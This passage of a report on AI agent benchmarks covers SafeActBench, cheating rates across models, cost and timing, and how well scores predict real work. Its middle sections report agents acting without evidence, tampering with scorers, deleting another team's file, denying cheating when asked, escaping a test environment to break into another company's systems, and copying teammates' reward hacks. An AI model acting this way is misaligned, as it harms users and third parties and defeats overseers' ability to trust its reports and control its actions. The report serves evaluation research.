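*OSWorld 2.0* includes safety reports on how agents handle sensitive steps, but these are separate from the completion score that leaderboards show. It also reports that agents spent less than 7% of their budget finding and repairing their own errors, so the accounts department or the user would probably have to find many of those errors.

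### Acting before checking

Checking only the final state can also miss a bad habit. An agent that refunds a charge reported as a duplicate without verifying it will still reach the correct state whenever the customer's claim is true.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeActBench, which tests whether an agent has established the necessary facts before it changes anything. A refund for charge C2, for example, might require evidence that C2 is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and has the stated amount. Reading the amount on charge C1 doesn't count, even if the two figures match. If the agent then has to tell the customer the refund's reference number, it must use the one the refund function returned.

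A program replays each run and checks these requirements, without using a model as a judge. Agents may gather the facts in any order that respects the dependencies. The 656 cases cover six areas, including healthcare, legal and financial work, and smart homes, and come in five types. In the first type, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other four, it has to investigate and then either act or hold back. Each figure below is an average over three runs with the model's own harness.

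| Model | Judge a proposed action (86 cases) | Investigate, then don't act (175) | One action (131) | A chain of actions (132) | Actions with branching dependencies (132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
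| GLM-5.2 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% |

The models nearly always recognized whether an action was justified when they were given the facts, but they did much worse when they had to collect the facts themselves. On the single-action cases, in 37% to 67% of the runs where a model attempted an action, it attempted one before the evidence was complete. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time it waited until it had the evidence, so acting too early explains nearly all its failures on these cases.

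The agent doesn't see the list of facts that the checker requires, so this standard may seem unfair. A human clerk might also refund a small charge on the customer's word, and the employer might accept that. But another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that the early actions aren't simply a sensible shortcut. In 43 single-action cases, they made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could no longer justify the action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash each still acted in 23 of the 43 cases, and GLM-5.2 in 20. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the function that should have supplied the record.

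A system message warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three models. Oddly, the models acted much less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases, when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the gap or looked like an attempt at manipulation.

Two agents with the same score can also fail in different ways. GLM-5.2 completed about a third of the single-action cases in each of two harnesses. In one harness, it acted too early in 66% of runs and failed to act in 1%. In the other, the figures were 29% and 37%. A bank would probably prefer the second agent, but couldn't identify it from the success rates alone.

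### Cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios and 20 models. Faisal reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, and that three kinds of behavior count as cheating:

- tampering with whatever scores the work
- reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose
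- crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

In one scenario, the agent has to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse when compiling software. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A checker that measured only free space would have passed this run.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
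|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, but the spread among Google's models shows that a model's rate can't be reliably inferred from its developer.

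These rates are averages over the scenarios, so an agent with a low rate may still cheat often in one of them. An agent with a rate of 0.8% could cheat in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem. The definition is also broad. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have been careless rather than dishonest, though the harm to the other team would be the same. Gray Swan keeps its test material private so that it stays out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check individual verdicts.

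In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). InternetUA describes a more damaging case from July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

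An agent can look up an answer without cheating. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, the expense-claim agent is supposed to copy the employee number from an earlier claim. The US standards agency NIST says an agent contaminates its solution if it uses information that the test's designers didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the real setting. NIST used a model to search old transcripts for cheating. People confirmed each reported case, but NIST warns that the search could have missed some.

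In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) avoids having to search for cheating by building a cheat into each command-line task and having software detect whether the agent uses it. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted cheats, but not of how often they invent their own.

All these tests could also understate the problem for a company that runs many agents together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents in total. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

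Cheating in the narrow sense is fairly uncommon among users' complaints about agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A model labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, the usual technical term for cheating. It rated about a fifth of the incidents as significant or severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people can't complain about cheating they don't notice. The collection also has no count of tasks that went well, so these figures can't show how often agents misbehave.

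### Tasks from real work

Benchmark developers usually choose tasks with clear instructions and answers they can check. Two 2026 benchmarks started from work that people want done.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. The researchers worked with each company to identify its requirements, turned these into tasks with automatic scoring, and revised the tasks with the company's experts. They deliberately kept the vague wording, the mix of PDFs, spreadsheets and images, and the standards a professional would take for granted.

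The best of 14 combinations of model and product, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's product, so a buyer who knew only the model's name could misjudge its score by 11 points. Scores also varied by type of work, from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources, so the overall score would be misleading for a recruitment firm.

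ShellBench, released in November 2026 by the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, has 100 tasks. The developers chose tasks that reflect everyday use and helped show how models differ. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes short requests in untidy workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and spreadsheets. The developers tested 13 models in five harnesses, and the best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, completed about six in ten tasks.

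Omitted information accounted for 51% of failures, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information. So in about 44% of all failures, the agent had the right facts but left them out of its work.

ShellBench also found inconsistent performance. Rubio-Licht writes that GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 75% to 49% when the developers ran the test two more times. Chance would rarely change an average over 100 tasks that much. More likely, the agent completed 75% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 49% in all three, which would fit its overall rate of 62.5%.

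GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% on the OSWorld tasks in CUA-SPEEDRUN, 28 points higher than on ShellBench. The two sets of tasks are different, so the drop may be due to harder tasks rather than untidy workspaces. Lu and colleagues' claim that AlphaEval scores are evidence of a gap between research and production has the same weakness. A better test would give agents the same ShellBench tasks twice, once in the original workspace and once with the irrelevant files removed and the request spelled out. Much higher scores in the second version would show that tidy benchmarks overstate agents' abilities, while similar scores would suggest that the tasks are hard even without the clutter.

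Tasks from real companies don't necessarily represent work at other companies. AlphaEval's 94 tasks come from only seven firms, all of which had already decided that agents suited their business. Adding more tasks from those firms would reveal little about others. ShellBench has a different complication, since OpenClaw is also one of the harnesses in the test.

### Time and cost

Success rates also leave out how long the agent takes and what it costs. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that existing timings are hard to compare because researchers run agents on different machines, with different virtual machine software and network delays. CUA-SPEEDRUN runs every agent on the same hosted setup. The clock starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so the measured time excludes preparing the computer and checking the result.

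Agents with similar scores differed greatly in cost and time. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting matched GPT-6 Astra's best score of 91.6%. Both took a little over two minutes per task, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71. Kimi K3 at its maximum setting scored the same as GPT-6 Astra at its high setting but took 4.4 times as long. On a selection of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 75.0%, taking about 15 minutes and costing $7.39 per task. With more reasoning, it scored 76.9% but took 35% longer.

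Less reasoning doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took an average of 492 seconds per OSWorld task at its low reasoning setting, compared with 268 seconds at medium, and scored 33.6% rather than 57.6%. At the low setting it made more useless moves, such as repeatedly trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, so it needed 56 steps instead of 32.5.

A faster computer can slow an agent down. Standard test software takes two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to at most 28 milliseconds, and GPT-6 Astra then sometimes received a screenshot taken before the program had responded. In one run, it opened the "Save As" dialog, received a screenshot that didn't yet show it, and requested another 5.8 seconds later. An agent's speed in a benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of its speed on a company's own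 machines.

The price of the model may matter less than the price of checking its work. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.01 per run and completed 62.5% of tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.17 and completed 61.4%. Suppose that a person spends five minutes checking each result, at $30 an hour, and that a failed task goes back to the agent with the same chance of success as before. The cost of each correct result is then

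(cost of a run + cost of a check) / success rate

This is about $5.60 for GPT-6 Astra and $4.35 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a sixfold difference in price per run becomes a difference of less than a third. If the work needs checking anyway, an agent whose results are easy to check could be a better purchase than a cheaper one.

### Do benchmark scores predict results in use?

These omissions may not matter, because a test can be useful without resembling the work it predicts. If agents that do well on short, well-defined tasks also do well in offices, buyers can rely on those tasks, which are cheaper and easier to repeat.

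For CUA-SPEEDRUN, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for a small set of tasks that would rank agents in the same order as a whole benchmark. They tested their method by leaving out one agent at a time, choosing tasks using the other agents' results, and comparing the missing agent's score on the small set with its full score. For OSWorld, 50 of 295 tasks were enough for a rank correlation of at least 0.95, where 1 means the same order, so the other 245 tasks added almost nothing to the ranking.

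But those 50 tasks predict results on more tasks of the same kind. Predicting results on a different kind of work is harder. Gemini 3.8 Flash equaled GPT-6 Astra's best score on OSWorld, but on OSWorld 2.0 it never got much above 60%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 76.9%. In SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 tied for first place at judging proposed actions and came last at carrying them out. In both cases the simpler test was too easy, and once several agents score above 90%, the small differences between them are unlikely to predict much.

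The value of a prediction also depends on who is using it. A buyer choosing between two agents only needs to know which is better, so a benchmark that ranks them correctly is enough. A safety assessor needs to know how often an agent will corrupt a record or send money to the wrong account. A benchmark that doesn't count such events is useless for that purpose, even if it ranks every agent correctly.

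To test directly whether benchmark scores predict performance in deployment, a study could give several agents a random sample of a company's actual work, have people check the results, and compare them with the agents' benchmark scores. None of the studies above does this. The test would need a fair number of agents, because with only three, a worthless benchmark would match the real ranking by chance one time in six. Companies also tend to try only agents that have already scored well, and to give them only work that seems suitable. Comparing agents with similarly high scores on hand-picked work would make even a useful benchmark look uninformative.

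Many companies probably don't have the necessary records either. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 firms that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging it. At 19, developers did the testing as a side task.

More realistic benchmarks would help only up to a point, because realism makes results harder to compare. AlphaEval's scoring is meant to change as the companies' needs change, so next year's scores may not be comparable with this year's. OSWorld 2.0 uses imitation websites, which are less realistic but easier to control. For LegacyWorld, experts checked some of the workflows on live business systems, but Reintjes and colleagues ran the agents only in disposable virtual machines. Researchers can't responsibly use real patient records to count how many an agent corrupts. They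 also can't reset real records after every run, so they can't repeat the same task 20 times to see how often the agent fails.
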